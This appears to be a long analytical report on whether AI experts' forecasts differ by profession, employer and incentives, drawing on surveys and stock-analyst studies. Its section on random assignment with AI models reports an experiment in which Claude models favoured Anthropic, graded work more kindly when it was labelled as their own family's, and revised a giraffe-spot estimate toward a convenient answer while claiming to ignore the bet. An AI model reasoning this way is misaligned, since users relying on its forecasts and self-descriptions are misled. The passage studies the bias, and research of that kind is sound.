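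Dries and colleagues surveyed technologists, economists and other labour market experts, writers, policymakers and "engaged citizens" about what they expected. Respondents rated statements from 1 (they could not see this happening) to 5 (it would happen much faster than people now believe), with 3 meaning it would happen in the distant future and 4 in the near future. The table shows how many articles contained each narrative and the average ratings from three of the groups.

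| Narrative | Articles | Technologists | Economists | Writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and algorithms govern society | 276 | 3.08 | 2.99 | 2.91 |
| The rich hoard resources while the planet burns | 235 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 3.77 |
| Workers keep learning new skills | 220 | 4.36 | 4.22 | 4.03 |
| AI extends what workers can do | 175 | 4.40 | 4.14 | 3.87 |
| AI surpasses human intelligence | 171 | 2.17 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
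| Automation causes mass unemployment | 107 | 2.44 | 2.69 | 2.96 |
| People work less and receive a basic income | 61 | 2.93 | 2.50 | 2.60 |

The three columns are very similar. Every group gave its highest ratings to new skills and AI that extends human work, and its lowest to AI that surpasses people. The groups differed slightly in how strongly they held these views. Esade's *Can we predict the future of work?*, a business school's account of the research, overstates the differences in the survey when it claims that technology experts, economists and writers "all had very different ideas".

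The clearest differences are between technologists and writers. Technologists believed more strongly that AI would extend human work, and writers believed more strongly in mass unemployment. Economists were between them on both. The paper says economists rated new skills highest of all the groups, but in its table policymakers (4.39) and technologists (4.36) gave higher ratings. It also says writers rated the two darkest narratives significantly higher than other people did, but the follow-up tests found a significant difference only between writers and technologists.

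The survey also measured optimism as a personality trait, which averaged 5.23 for technologists, 5.20 for policymakers, 5.13 for economists and 4.77 for writers. Writers seem gloomier than the rest, but economists were almost as optimistic as technologists. The economists doubted that AI would disrupt the job market but were hopeful about growth. The technologists' favourite narrative, in which AI extends human work, is closer to what Makridakis calls pragmatism than to what he calls optimism.

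BI Norwegian Business School's *So you think you can predict the future of work?* reports answers from the same 570 people about four extreme scenarios. All five groups thought "business as usual" was the most realistic, so by that measure every group was sceptical. Journalists and engaged citizens also preferred it, while the other three groups preferred a future of lifelong learning and robots that work alongside people. People's professions may therefore be more closely related to their hopes than to their forecasts.

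The published statistics are enough to estimate how much of the variation in belief goes with the five groups. For five of the seven narratives, Dries and colleagues report F, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. With five groups and 570 people, the share of variation between groups is:

4F / (4F + 565)

Differences between groups account for 2.9% of the variation in ratings for mass unemployment (F = 4.22), 7.9% for new skills, 5.6% for AI that extends human work and about 2% for the rich hoarding resources. In every case, more than nine tenths of the variation is between people in the same group. If ratings within each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen writer would rate mass unemployment higher than a randomly chosen technologist only about 64% of the time.

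Dries and colleagues joke that "we can't predict the future of work, but we can predict your prediction". These figures don't support that boast.

The survey has other weaknesses. Its organisers recruited people from chosen groups rather than at random, so the averages depend partly on whom they approached. The scale also mixes how likely something is with how soon it will happen. When asked what "the distant future" meant, technologists gave an average of 102 years and economists 56, and answers within each group varied enormously, so two people who both chose 3 could have had very different dates in mind. IESEG's *The future of work* describes a later article in which the three scholars averaged the groups' predictions into a single timeline, which must be much less precise than it looks.

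The answers also predate ChatGPT. The business school published its summary in June 2021, and Dries and colleagues thought belief in AI surpassing people would be significantly higher if they repeated the survey. The results are better evidence of how much professions differ than of what their members expect today.

### Companies and universities

Differences between AI experts at companies and those at universities are also small. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 63% of experts at private companies expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 55% of those at universities. Both figures are majorities, so the best guess is that an expert from either group expects a positive effect.

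Among all the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive effect. This 27-point gap could explain part of the eight-point gap between company and university experts if company experts were more often men. To explain all of it, the share of men would have to be about 30 percentage points higher among company experts than among university experts (8 divided by 27), so gender probably does not account for the whole difference.

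The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a very similar question in 2026, and 57.5% of its experts expected a positive effect, close to the 56% of all experts in Pew's survey. The share was 12 points higher among its superforecasters, which is also a larger gap than the one between companies and universities.

The AI Impacts survey of 2023 shows a similar pattern. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to divide probability among five possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The table gives the median probabilities for each type of employer.

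| Outcome | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes but no less worried about bad ones. Both groups also gave a median of 5% on a separate question about human extinction. These answers suggest that industry researchers don't dismiss the worst risks, at least when they answer anonymously.

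Two groups can hold different views and still have the same median, because people favour round numbers. If the typical estimate were 4% in one group and 6% in the other, many people in both might write 5%, and the medians would be equal. The survey also probably under-represents the leading AI companies, where a difference might be greatest.

In interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, which suggests a larger difference on this question. This comparison is the most recent and bears directly on how fast AI will develop, but it covers only 25 people. Even if they were split almost equally between companies and universities, a gap of up to 39 percentage points between the two groups' answers could easily be due to chance.

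### What 14 people can show

Margins of error matter even more in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 people who work or study in AI. Field sent it to about 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% answered. He reports that 66.3% were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were AI safety researchers and 8.1% did something else.

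These percentages fit 86 answers, from 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. They don't fit all 111 respondents, since 16.3% of 111, for example, is 18.1 people. The other 25 probably never gave their occupation, as Field notes that only 87 people reached the last third of the survey.

Suppose half of the academics and half of the industry staff in the wider population agree with some statement. Random samples of 57 and 14 people will rarely show exactly 50% in both groups. The usual 95% margin for the difference between them is:

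1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 57 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 14) = 1.96 × √(0.0044 + 0.0179) ≈ 0.29

The difference between the academics' and industry staff's rates of agreement has a margin of error of about 29 percentage points. If 50% of the academics and 75% of the industry staff agreed with a statement, the 25-point gap would fall within that margin, and the two populations might still hold the same view.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the small size of the industry group. With 1,000 academics instead of 57, the margin would still be about 26 points, because only 14 people in the survey were from industry. A survey would need about 300 people in each group to distinguish an eight-point gap like Pew's from chance. The margin also doesn't account for the 90% who did not reply, who may hold different views from those who did.

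Field's respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). His published averages imply that 55 academics, 14 people in industry and 7 safety researchers rated them.

| Statement | Industry | Academics | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 2.93 | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 2.29 | 2.40 | 3.57 |
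| AI companies and users can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

Academics and industry staff barely differed. Their largest gap on any of the nine statements was 0.43 points, on whether safety work wastes time, with a margin of error of about 0.7. Industry staff disagreed more with that statement, which one would not expect if their employers' interests determined their answers. They were also no more likely than academics to think existing methods could produce AGI. But 14 people are too few to show that the two groups agree.

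Field also asked when people should build AGI, which concerns preferences rather than forecasts. He writes that "36" industry professionals wanted rapid development. Since only 14 gave their occupation, he must mean 36%, or five people. One more person would have raised the share to 43%.

### Safety researchers

The gap between safety researchers and other experts is much larger. Field's seven safety researchers scored 1.70 points lower than the academics on whether people overstate catastrophic risks, with a margin of roughly 0.9. A difference this large can be detectable even in a group this small. The safety researchers were also much less confident that people could turn off a dangerous system, and more inclined to think existing methods could produce AGI.

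The survey responses are not enough to show what safety researchers in general believe. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also paid for the survey and in which he took part. People who choose the same fellowship probably share more assumptions than safety researchers in different countries or companies do. Comparing forecasts by profession is also partly circular, because people's forecasts can influence which profession they choose.

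Another explanation for scepticism about AI risk, Field suggests, is that many experts don't know the research on it. Only 21% of his respondents said they had fair or good knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Respondents who knew more about it were less likely to think others overstated catastrophic risks.

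However, the correlation was only −0.23, so knowledge of the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Part of the correlation may come from safety researchers in the sample, who know their field's vocabulary and worry more about risk. People who are already worried may also read more about the subject and learn the term that way.

An experiment in Field's survey provides better evidence. He randomly assigned each person one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. People rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more worried, but the changes were too small to rule out chance, and the type of text made little difference.

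This is evidence against Field's explanation, because a good introduction should have changed people's views more if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism. But the evidence is weak, because reading a passage for less than five minutes is very different from studying for months. People had much more time in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, and the sceptics still hardly changed their forecasts. The collaboration's results can't show how professions differ, though, because the organisers chose participants partly for their views.

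### Experience, citations and time spent thinking

Grace and colleagues tested whether experienced or influential researchers gave different dates for HLMI than newcomers did, as one might expect if expertise determined forecasts. Neither the number of years respondents had worked in their field nor how often other researchers cited them had a significant effect.

The lack of a significant result does not prove that seniority has no effect, but 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI, so a difference of several decades between beginners and veterans would probably have been obvious. Seniority therefore seems to be a poor reason to trust one AI researcher's date over another's. Nearly all of the respondents had recently published at a leading venue, so a comparison with people who had never studied AI could still show that knowledge matters.

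Forecasts differed clearly by where researchers had studied. Those who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Their median probability of human extinction was 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the cause is education, culture, the type of research or the choice to answer the survey. But if employers in one sector hire more people who studied in Asia than employers in another, a comparison between the sectors would partly reflect this difference.

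Grace and colleagues also report that people who had thought more about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were less hopeful. Among those who had thought about them a lot or a great deal, 41% gave more than a 10% probability to an extremely good outcome, compared with 68% of those who had thought about them little. The figures for an extremely bad outcome were 71% and 34%.

These percentages conflict with another table in the same paper, if both describe the same people. If only 41% of the thoughtful group gave an extremely good outcome more than a 10% chance, the group's median can't be above 10%, but the other table lists it as 15%. If 71% gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, the median must be above 10%, but the other table lists it as 5%.

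Answers to the separate question about extinction give some support to the idea that people who think more about AI worry more. The median was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought about it little. The difference is modest, and Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about AI because they are already worried. The result is therefore not a reason to believe that further thought would make an optimist pessimistic.

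### When the group and the question change together

Some comparisons between groups are misleading because researchers asked them different questions. For example, 43.3% of the 60 people in the 2009 conference poll expected AGI before 2030. In a 2016 poll, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked instead about superintelligence, and 67.5% of his 80 respondents thought it was more than 25 years away.

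The polls don't establish that people who attend AGI conferences are far more optimistic about dates than other AI researchers, because the two groups answered different questions. The conference attendees were asked about AGI, which only has to match people, while the other researchers were asked about superintelligence, which has to far surpass them. The polls also used different deadlines and took place in different years. A fair comparison would need both groups' forecasts for both AGI and superintelligence.

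| Group | AGI before 2030 | Superintelligence within 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| People at the AGI conference | 43.3% | Unknown |
| Etzioni's respondents | Unknown | At most 32.5% |

The published figures are compatible with either a small or a large difference between the groups' forecasts. If 30% of the people at the conference would have expected superintelligence within 25 years, the groups could have given almost the same answer to the same question, and the different definitions would explain most of the apparent disagreement. If 60% would have expected it, the groups would have differed by at least 27 points on the same question.

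Statisticians call this confounding, because the effects of the group and the question are mixed together. A larger sample would make the two percentages more precise, but it would not show how each group would have answered the other group's question. Researchers could solve the problem by asking both groups both questions, or by randomly assigning a question to each person within each group.

The danger is serious because changing the definition can, by itself, change forecasts greatly. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the same people's combined forecasts ranged from 12 years for the easiest level of AI to 56 years for the hardest. Both old polls are now useful mainly as history because their respondents answered before today's language models existed.

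Forecasts by AI company leaders and other experts are similarly hard to compare. According to Sarma and colleagues, some leaders expected AGI within one to four years of early 2026, whereas the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects it in 2050, if it arrives this century. This gap of 20 years or more is the largest between people in different roles, but the leaders chose their own definitions of AGI, while the panel had to use a detailed one that included a limit on cost.

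Different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. Amodei's "powerful AI" has to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which is in some respects harder to achieve than the panel's AGI. If he had used the panel's definition, his date might have been even earlier.

But the leaders are not a representative sample of any larger group. Journalists are more likely to report a chief executive who gives a striking date than one who declines to guess, and the panel's median does not show that some of its members expect AGI very soon. It would be fairer to ask leaders, their employees and academics the same question privately. For now, the early dates from a few chief executives are weak evidence of what company staff in general believe.

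### How large the differences are

Percentages and five-point ratings are hard to compare directly, so the table gives the share of variation in each that lies between groups. These shares are estimates calculated from the published figures.

| Comparison | Question | Gap in average answers | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five professional groups (Dries and colleagues) | Will AI extend human work? | 0.53 points between technologists and writers | 6% |
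| Five professional groups (Dries and colleagues) | Will automation cause mass unemployment? | 0.52 points between writers and technologists | 3% |
| Companies and universities (Pew Research Center) | Will AI be good for the United States? | 8 percentage points | Less than 1% |
| Men and women (Pew Research Center) | Will AI be good for the United States? | 27 percentage points | 6% |
| Industry and academia (Field) | Do people overstate catastrophic risks? | 0.30 points, within the margin of error | 1% |
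| Safety researchers and academics (Field) | Do people overstate catastrophic risks? | 1.70 points | About 20% |

The most common difference is that company staff are slightly more hopeful than academics about AI's effects. It appears in both the Pew and AI Impacts surveys, which used different questions and samples. Field's averages on catastrophic risk show the same pattern, but would not be convincing alone. The two groups seem to differ on how likely good outcomes are, since their median probabilities for the worst outcomes were the same in the AI Impacts survey.

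Writers were more pessimistic in both the Belgian newspapers and the survey that followed, but the same team collected both datasets in one country. The difference between safety researchers and academics is by far the largest in the table, but it also comes from the smallest group. It would probably shrink in a broader sample, though it is so large that it is unlikely to disappear.

There is less evidence on when people expect AGI. None of the large surveys above shows that ordinary company researchers expect it much earlier than academics do. A few company leaders give the earliest dates, so someone's position within a company may matter more than whether they work for one.

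Forecasts vary much more between individuals than between most of these groups. Among the 1,321 AI researchers described earlier, the middle 90% of estimates for the probability of an existential catastrophe ran from 0% to 70%. The median estimate for extinction was 5% in both industry and academia.

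## Whether incentives cause the differences

Company staff are slightly more hopeful about AI than academics, and a few company leaders give the earliest dates for AGI. These gaps don't show that anyone changed a forecast for money or status. To show that, a researcher would have to vary what people stand to gain while keeping their earlier beliefs and information the same. None of the surveys of AI experts described so far did this. Weaker evidence comes from old predictions, from people who gave something up to speak out, and from finance, where economists can measure the rewards for a convenient forecast.

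### Whether people date AI within their own lifetimes

Someone who hopes that AI will defeat ageing has a personal reason to expect it before they die. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named this supposed tendency the Maes-Garreau law, partly after Pattie Maes of MIT. Maes had reportedly looked at people who predicted that minds could be copied into computers and found that each expected this at about the time they would turn 70, but nobody kept her data.

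Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on predictions of human-level AI. They used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. They could estimate how long the person would live in 55 cases. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the person's expected death, so they rejected the law.

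The 22% is hard to interpret without knowing how many predictions would fall in the same ten-year window by chance. If the gaps between predicted date and expected death were spread evenly over 50 years, the window would contain 20% of them. The real gaps were less evenly spread, but 22% is roughly what one might see if people ignored their own lifespans.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a clearer result from a later test. The correlation between people's age and their predicted wait for AI was −0.017, which is practically zero. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they turned 80, older people would predict much shorter waits, with a 30-year-old putting it 50 years away and a 70-year-old only ten.

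Selection is less of a problem when comparing forecasters by age than by employer, because people with early timelines can choose to join AI companies but can't choose their age. The result counts against strong wishful thinking of this kind. However, AI Impacts points out that human-level AI would not directly save anyone from death, whereas copying a mind might, so the law could still hold for other technologies. Neither test covers salaries, shares or grants.

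Armstrong and Sotala also looked for a career motive. A researcher who predicts AI in about 20 years makes her work seem relevant, but she may have retired before anyone can prove her wrong. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). This pattern fits the career motive, but "about 20 years" is also a natural answer for someone with only a vague idea.

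### An error in the comparison of experts with others

A spreadsheet error led Armstrong and Sotala to conclude that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Both acknowledge the error, which AI Impacts describes in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* Sarma and colleagues cite the conclusion as a reason to doubt expert timelines.

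The dataset had no column showing who was an expert. It had a column for how each person had arrived at the prediction, and one of the eight possible entries was "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala apparently read this entry as a label for experts. It appeared on 62 predictions, the same number as the expert predictions in their paper. An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts could count as an expert. Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were in both groups.

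The comparison is therefore no evidence that AI experts know more about dates than everyone else, or that they know just as little.

AI Impacts cleaned the dataset, which left 65 predictions, and sorted people by field instead. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median date for human-level AI of 2033 among researchers who worked specifically on AGI, 2051 among other AI researchers, 2031 among futurists and 2101 among everyone else. The last two groups had only six people each, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

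In Armstrong's corrected figures, the career pattern is strongest among AGI researchers, who put AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions (7 of 13), compared with 27% for other AI researchers. One would expect this if people whose work depends on AGI prefer a date that is close but hard to check. But 13 predictions is a small sample, and AGI researchers may simply have believed that AGI was about 20 years away.

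### Why AGI researchers expected AI sooner

The 18-year gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers may reflect self-interest, since AGI researchers gain most if people think AGI is close. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) discusses three other explanations. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people often do (the planning fallacy). They may know more than other AI researchers. Or people who think AGI is close may be more likely to work on it (a selection effect).

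Grace hoped that the shape of the two groups' forecasts would show which of the three explanations was right, but found that all three fitted the data about equally well. To see why, suppose eight AI researchers expect human-level AI in 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 years, so their median is 45.

- If AGI researchers start from the same views but the planning fallacy halves every estimate, their answers run from 5 to 40 years, with a median of 22.5.
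- If only the four most hopeful people go into AGI research, and nobody changes their mind, the answers run from 10 to 40 years, with a median of 25.

A sample of 13 AGI researchers and 16 others is too small to distinguish these two patterns, and even the gap between the groups is uncertain. Of the 13 AGI researchers, 11 gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. If the two groups had the same views, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.

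AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that selection probably explains part of the gap, and treats the whole gap of about two decades as a rough upper limit on selection's effect. Grace finds it hard to imagine that selection has no effect. Both accept that AGI researchers could simply be better informed.

The same dataset allows a rough test of whether people who expect early dates are more likely to make public predictions. AI Impacts compared people who volunteered predictions in public with similar people who answered surveys. The surveys gave dates about a decade later, though only about half of them differed noticeably from the public statements. For AI researchers, the median was 2051 in public statements and 2062 in a set of interviews. For AGI researchers, the medians were 2033 and 2031, so public statements were not earlier in the group with the most obvious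 incentive to predict early dates.

This comparison holds people's field roughly constant, but it compares different people. Someone who expects AI soon has more exciting news to share, so she may be more likely to speak up without changing her forecast.

### Following people who change jobs

Surveying the same people before and after they change jobs removes much of the selection effect, because each person's temperament, education and earlier beliefs are the same in both surveys. Researchers also need to survey people who don't change jobs. Everyone may shorten their timelines after an impressive new model appears, and without that comparison, the shift would look like an effect of the new job.

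Suppose a large group of academics say when they expect AGI, and some of them then join AI companies. Two years later, everyone in the group gives a new forecast. The figures in this example are invented.

| | First survey | Second survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics who join companies | 2045 | 2039 | 6 years earlier |
| Academics who stay | 2055 | 2051 | 4 years earlier |
| Gap | 10 years | 12 years | 2 years wider |

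If the movers had stayed, they would presumably have shortened their timelines by four years like everyone else. The other two years of their change are associated with the move. Economists call this method difference in differences. A researcher who ran only the second survey would find a 12-year gap between company staff and academics and might attribute all of it to company salaries, even though the gap was already ten years before anyone changed jobs.

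The remaining two years can't be attributed to incentives alone. The movers now own shares in an AI company, but they have also seen unreleased models and spent two years listening to colleagues who expect AGI soon. Some people also apply to AI companies because they have just started to take AGI seriously, and their timelines would have kept getting shorter wherever they worked. Surveying people several times before they move would show whether their timelines were already getting shorter.

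People who leave AI companies can help separate the effects of knowledge and incentives on forecasts. An engineer who resigns still remembers what she saw, so any effect of that knowledge should last until the information goes out of date, while any effect of her stake in the company should fade once the stake is gone. But former employees often keep their shares. A better test would be an employee who sells her shares but keeps her job, because she loses part of her stake and none of her information. She may have sold, though, because she had already become less hopeful.

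Such a study would also have to be large. If individual changes in timelines have a standard deviation of 15 years, it would need about 430 people who move from a university to an AI company and 430 who stay for a margin of error of two years. The Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey had only 264 participants, and few of them can have made that move in the nine months it covered.

The cases of famous individuals give only partial evidence of whether incentives cause the differences. Hinton said he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, so the incentives of his job seem to have limited what he said. But he was already worried before he resigned, so leaving can't have caused the worry. Nobody can know what he would have said in 2023 if he had never worked for Google.

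Yann LeCun argued that large language models would not reach human level while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was spending heavily on them. His view stayed the same when he later left to start a company based on his own approach. This suggests that his beliefs shaped his career more than the reverse. But he now has a financial interest in his view of language models, which could make it harder for him to give up. His story and Hinton's can illustrate the explanations but not test them, because we can't observe what either man would believe if he had stayed in the same job.

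### Statements against interest

People rarely tell lies that harm themselves, so a statement against the speaker's interests is usually more credible than one that serves them. The less likely an insincere person would be to make the statement, the more credible it is.

Suppose a chief executive who really fears AI has a 60% chance of calling for a slowdown, and one who only wants an advantage has a 20% chance. Hearing the call should then triple the odds that the executive is sincere. But if a slowdown would also help the company, the insincere executive's chance of calling for one might be 50%, and the call would multiply the odds by only 1.2.

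Whether the proposals in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* would cost Anthropic money is disputed. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic earns money from releasing better models, so a slowdown would seem to hurt it. A sceptic can answer that coordination would also hold back Anthropic's rivals, and could protect a leading company from those catching up. The only step Anthropic promised to take on its own was to admit outside evaluators, which does not in itself slow progress.

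The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter had less influence over their companies than a chief executive and more reason to fear for their jobs. But signing alongside many colleagues is less risky than speaking alone, and some signatories may gain respect among the people whose opinion matters most to them. Signatures are also a poor guide to what the whole staff believes. If 3% of a company's employees sign a letter, the other 97% may disagree, may agree but fear the consequences, or may never have read it.

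The clearest financial sacrifice came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026. NDTV reported that he left before he had earned the right to keep his equity, and he warned that AI could kill all humans. The money he gave up can't have been his motive for the warning. But he may have had other reasons to leave, or expected something in return, such as attention or a better position elsewhere. He may also have given up less than it seems, because someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years has little use for shares that pay out later, though this assumes he believed his own warning.

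However, a person can sincerely hold a belief, and even give up a fortune for it, and still be wrong. All three cases are also mainly about danger, so they provide little evidence on whether incentives distort the dates that company leaders give for AGI. Amodei still expected powerful AI very soon when he called for a slower pace, and that forecast suits his company well.

### What economists found among stock analysts

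Finance offers much better data. Stock analysts forecast companies' profits, and the companies publish the real figures within months. The analysts' employers often benefit from optimistic forecasts, because brokerage houses earn commissions when clients buy shares, and many also work as underwriters, selling companies' new shares to investors.

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, studied whether employers reward optimistic forecasts. They followed roughly 12,000 analysts at about 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They had no salary data, so they recorded which analysts moved to more or less prestigious houses.

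Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down. But among equally accurate analysts, those who were often more optimistic than the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. If 10 out of 100 of the other analysts moved up, 19 out of 100 of these optimists would.

What analysts were rewarded for also depended on their employer's interests. When they covered shares their employer had underwritten, accuracy mattered less to their careers and optimism mattered more. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock market boom of 1996 to 2000 than in the decade before, and there was slightly weaker evidence that optimism mattered more.

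Hong and Kubik therefore show that an incentive existed, but not that any analyst responded to it. Selection by employers could also explain the result, if they promoted naturally optimistic people who would have made the same forecasts anywhere.

Michaely and Womack's *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* compares the performance of shares recommended by the underwriter's own analysts with that of shares recommended by brokers with no such connection. An underwriter has worked closely with the company and should know it better. If that knowledge explained its analysts' enthusiasm, the shares they recommended should have done at least as well as the others. They did worse, and investors did not fully allow for the analysts' bias.

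This is strong evidence against the idea that the underwriters' analysts were optimistic because they knew more. It is weaker evidence against selection, since a company may choose an underwriter whose analysts already admire it. According to Hong and Kubik, Michaely and Womack also surveyed about 30 investment professionals, who favoured conflicts of interest over selection or errors of judgement as the explanation for the optimism. The comparison may even understate the problem because, as Agrawal and Chen (2008) point out in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, a firm with no current business from a company may still hope to win some. The supposedly independent brokers therefore had a reason to be optimistic too.

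The design closest to an experiment compares the same analyst's forecasts for different companies. In *Career concerns of banking analysts*, Horton, Serafeim and Wu report that analysts who forecast banks' profits were relatively optimistic about possible future employers in their first forecast of the year and relatively pessimistic in their last. Both forecasts would please the bank's managers, the last because it is easy to beat. The same analysts did not show this pattern for banks that were unlikely to hire them.

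The study compares forecasts by the same analyst, so temperament can't explain that difference. Better knowledge of some banks probably doesn't explain it either, since it is unlikely to make analysts too optimistic in spring and too pessimistic in winter. The pattern grew stronger after the Global Settlement, a legal agreement between American regulators and large investment banks, which the three economists treat as an outside shock to analysts' career prospects. Analysts who showed more of the bias were also more likely to move to a bank with a better reputation. Together, these results are convincing evidence that career incentives changed the forecasts.

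Things other than money from share sales can bias an analyst. Ke and Yu (2006) found signs that analysts biased their forecasts to stay on good terms with managers and get better access to private information. The results held whether or not the analyst's employer had an investment banking business.

Spindler (2006), in *Conflict or Credibility*, argues that conflicted research helped the market, because banks could use it to signal good inside news that companies could not safely announce under American securities law. Some of the enthusiasm probably did carry real information. But Michaely and Womack's results are hard to reconcile with signalling as the main explanation, since shares with good hidden news should not have done worse than the others.

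### What carries over from finance to AI

In finance, employers can reward both accuracy and convenient optimism, and professionals respond to these incentives even when their mistakes soon become public. Mistakes in AGI forecasts take longer to show, so incentives could affect those forecasts more. Finance also rewarded accuracy less in the late 1990s, and the same could happen in AI, where investors are again investing on the strength of stories about a new technology.

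Ke and Yu's finding may apply even to people who don't work for AI companies. Independent evaluators, academics and journalists often need early access to unreleased models, and a company can offer that access to people it likes. So an outsider with no shares in the company could still have a reason to avoid offending it. Nobody has shown that wanting access changes outsiders' forecasts of AGI.

Other features of the finance studies don't transfer well to AI. Forecasting is a stock analyst's job, whereas most AI researchers are paid to build or study models, and a supervisor may never know when a researcher expects AGI. The direction of the bias is also less obvious, because a brokerage house wants clients to buy, while an AI company can gain from excitement, from alarm, or from a reputation for being careful.

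### Random assignment with AI models

Researchers can't randomly assign people to jobs at Anthropic or Google, but they can randomly change which company a question mentions. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) did this with AI models as the forecasters. It told a model that the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, Meta, Google, DeepSeek, OpenAI or xAI, and asked for the probability that the AI bubble would burst within five years. Only the company changed between versions of the question, and the correct answer should not depend on where one user invests.

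Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability of a crash when the user mentioned Anthropic, an answer that favours the company. OpenAI's GPT showed no bias for or against OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

In the first test, the models may have taken the question to be about the particular company. A second test avoids this problem and concerns AGI directly. The models read a post by Gary Marcus arguing that large language models will not lead to AGI, with a company's name tagged at the end. They then estimated the probability that any company would reach AGI with such models. The results were similar. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 favoured Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro again leaned the other way.

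The design removes selection and most differences in knowledge, because the same model answers every version, but it doesn't show why the bias exists. Claude earns no salary and owns no shares, so its bias must come from training, perhaps from text that describes Anthropic favourably or from being taught how to behave. Betley and colleagues infer the models' preferences partly from the answers themselves. They also warn against ranking companies by these results, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models.

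A model that is neutral on one task can be biased on another. In a separate test, coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labeled as coming from different ones. Claude Code scored answers higher when they were labeled as an older Claude model's than when they were labeled as an older GPT model's. OpenAI's Codex did the opposite on one of two sets of answers. When the agents were told to rate fairly, Claude Code's bias disappeared but Codex's did not.

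The experiment also shows how a forecast can become biased without a deliberate lie. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user told them that an answer on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause, and an answer on the other side to a bad one. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 needed a figure of 40 million or less to help the good cause, but its first estimate was 54 million. It then tried a slightly smaller giraffe population, followed by fewer and fewer spots per giraffe, and got 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. Along the way, it wrote that it was ignoring the bet.

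Each revision was defensible, but the model stopped revising when it reached a convenient answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the convenient answer about 90% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the bet had no effect. GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time.

A person could reach a convenient date for AGI in the same way, by checking an unwelcome estimate more often than a welcome one. This is only an analogy, because the experiment was on models and did not measure how much an engineer's shares affect her forecast. The result matters more directly if people use such models to write about the future of AI, as Sarma and colleagues did.

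### A study that could separate the explanations

No single comparison can separate the effects of incentives, selection and knowledge on human experts' forecasts, but one study could combine several comparisons. It would begin with researchers who are about to apply for jobs at AI companies and similar researchers who are not. Everyone would forecast AGI, using the same definition, before any company made an offer.

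Researchers could question applicants who narrowly got a job and applicants who narrowly missed one, then question both groups again after a year or two. If hiring committees would have struggled to choose between them, the two groups should be alike in most respects, and who got the job would be partly random.

They would also randomly choose half of the participants to receive a confidential briefing on unreleased models. Separately, they would randomly assign half to forecast anonymously, while the others would know that their name and employer would appear beside their forecasts.

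| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Applicants and non-applicants, before any job offers | Selection |
| People with and without the briefing | Knowledge of unreleased models |
| Named and anonymous answers | Pressure on what people say in public |
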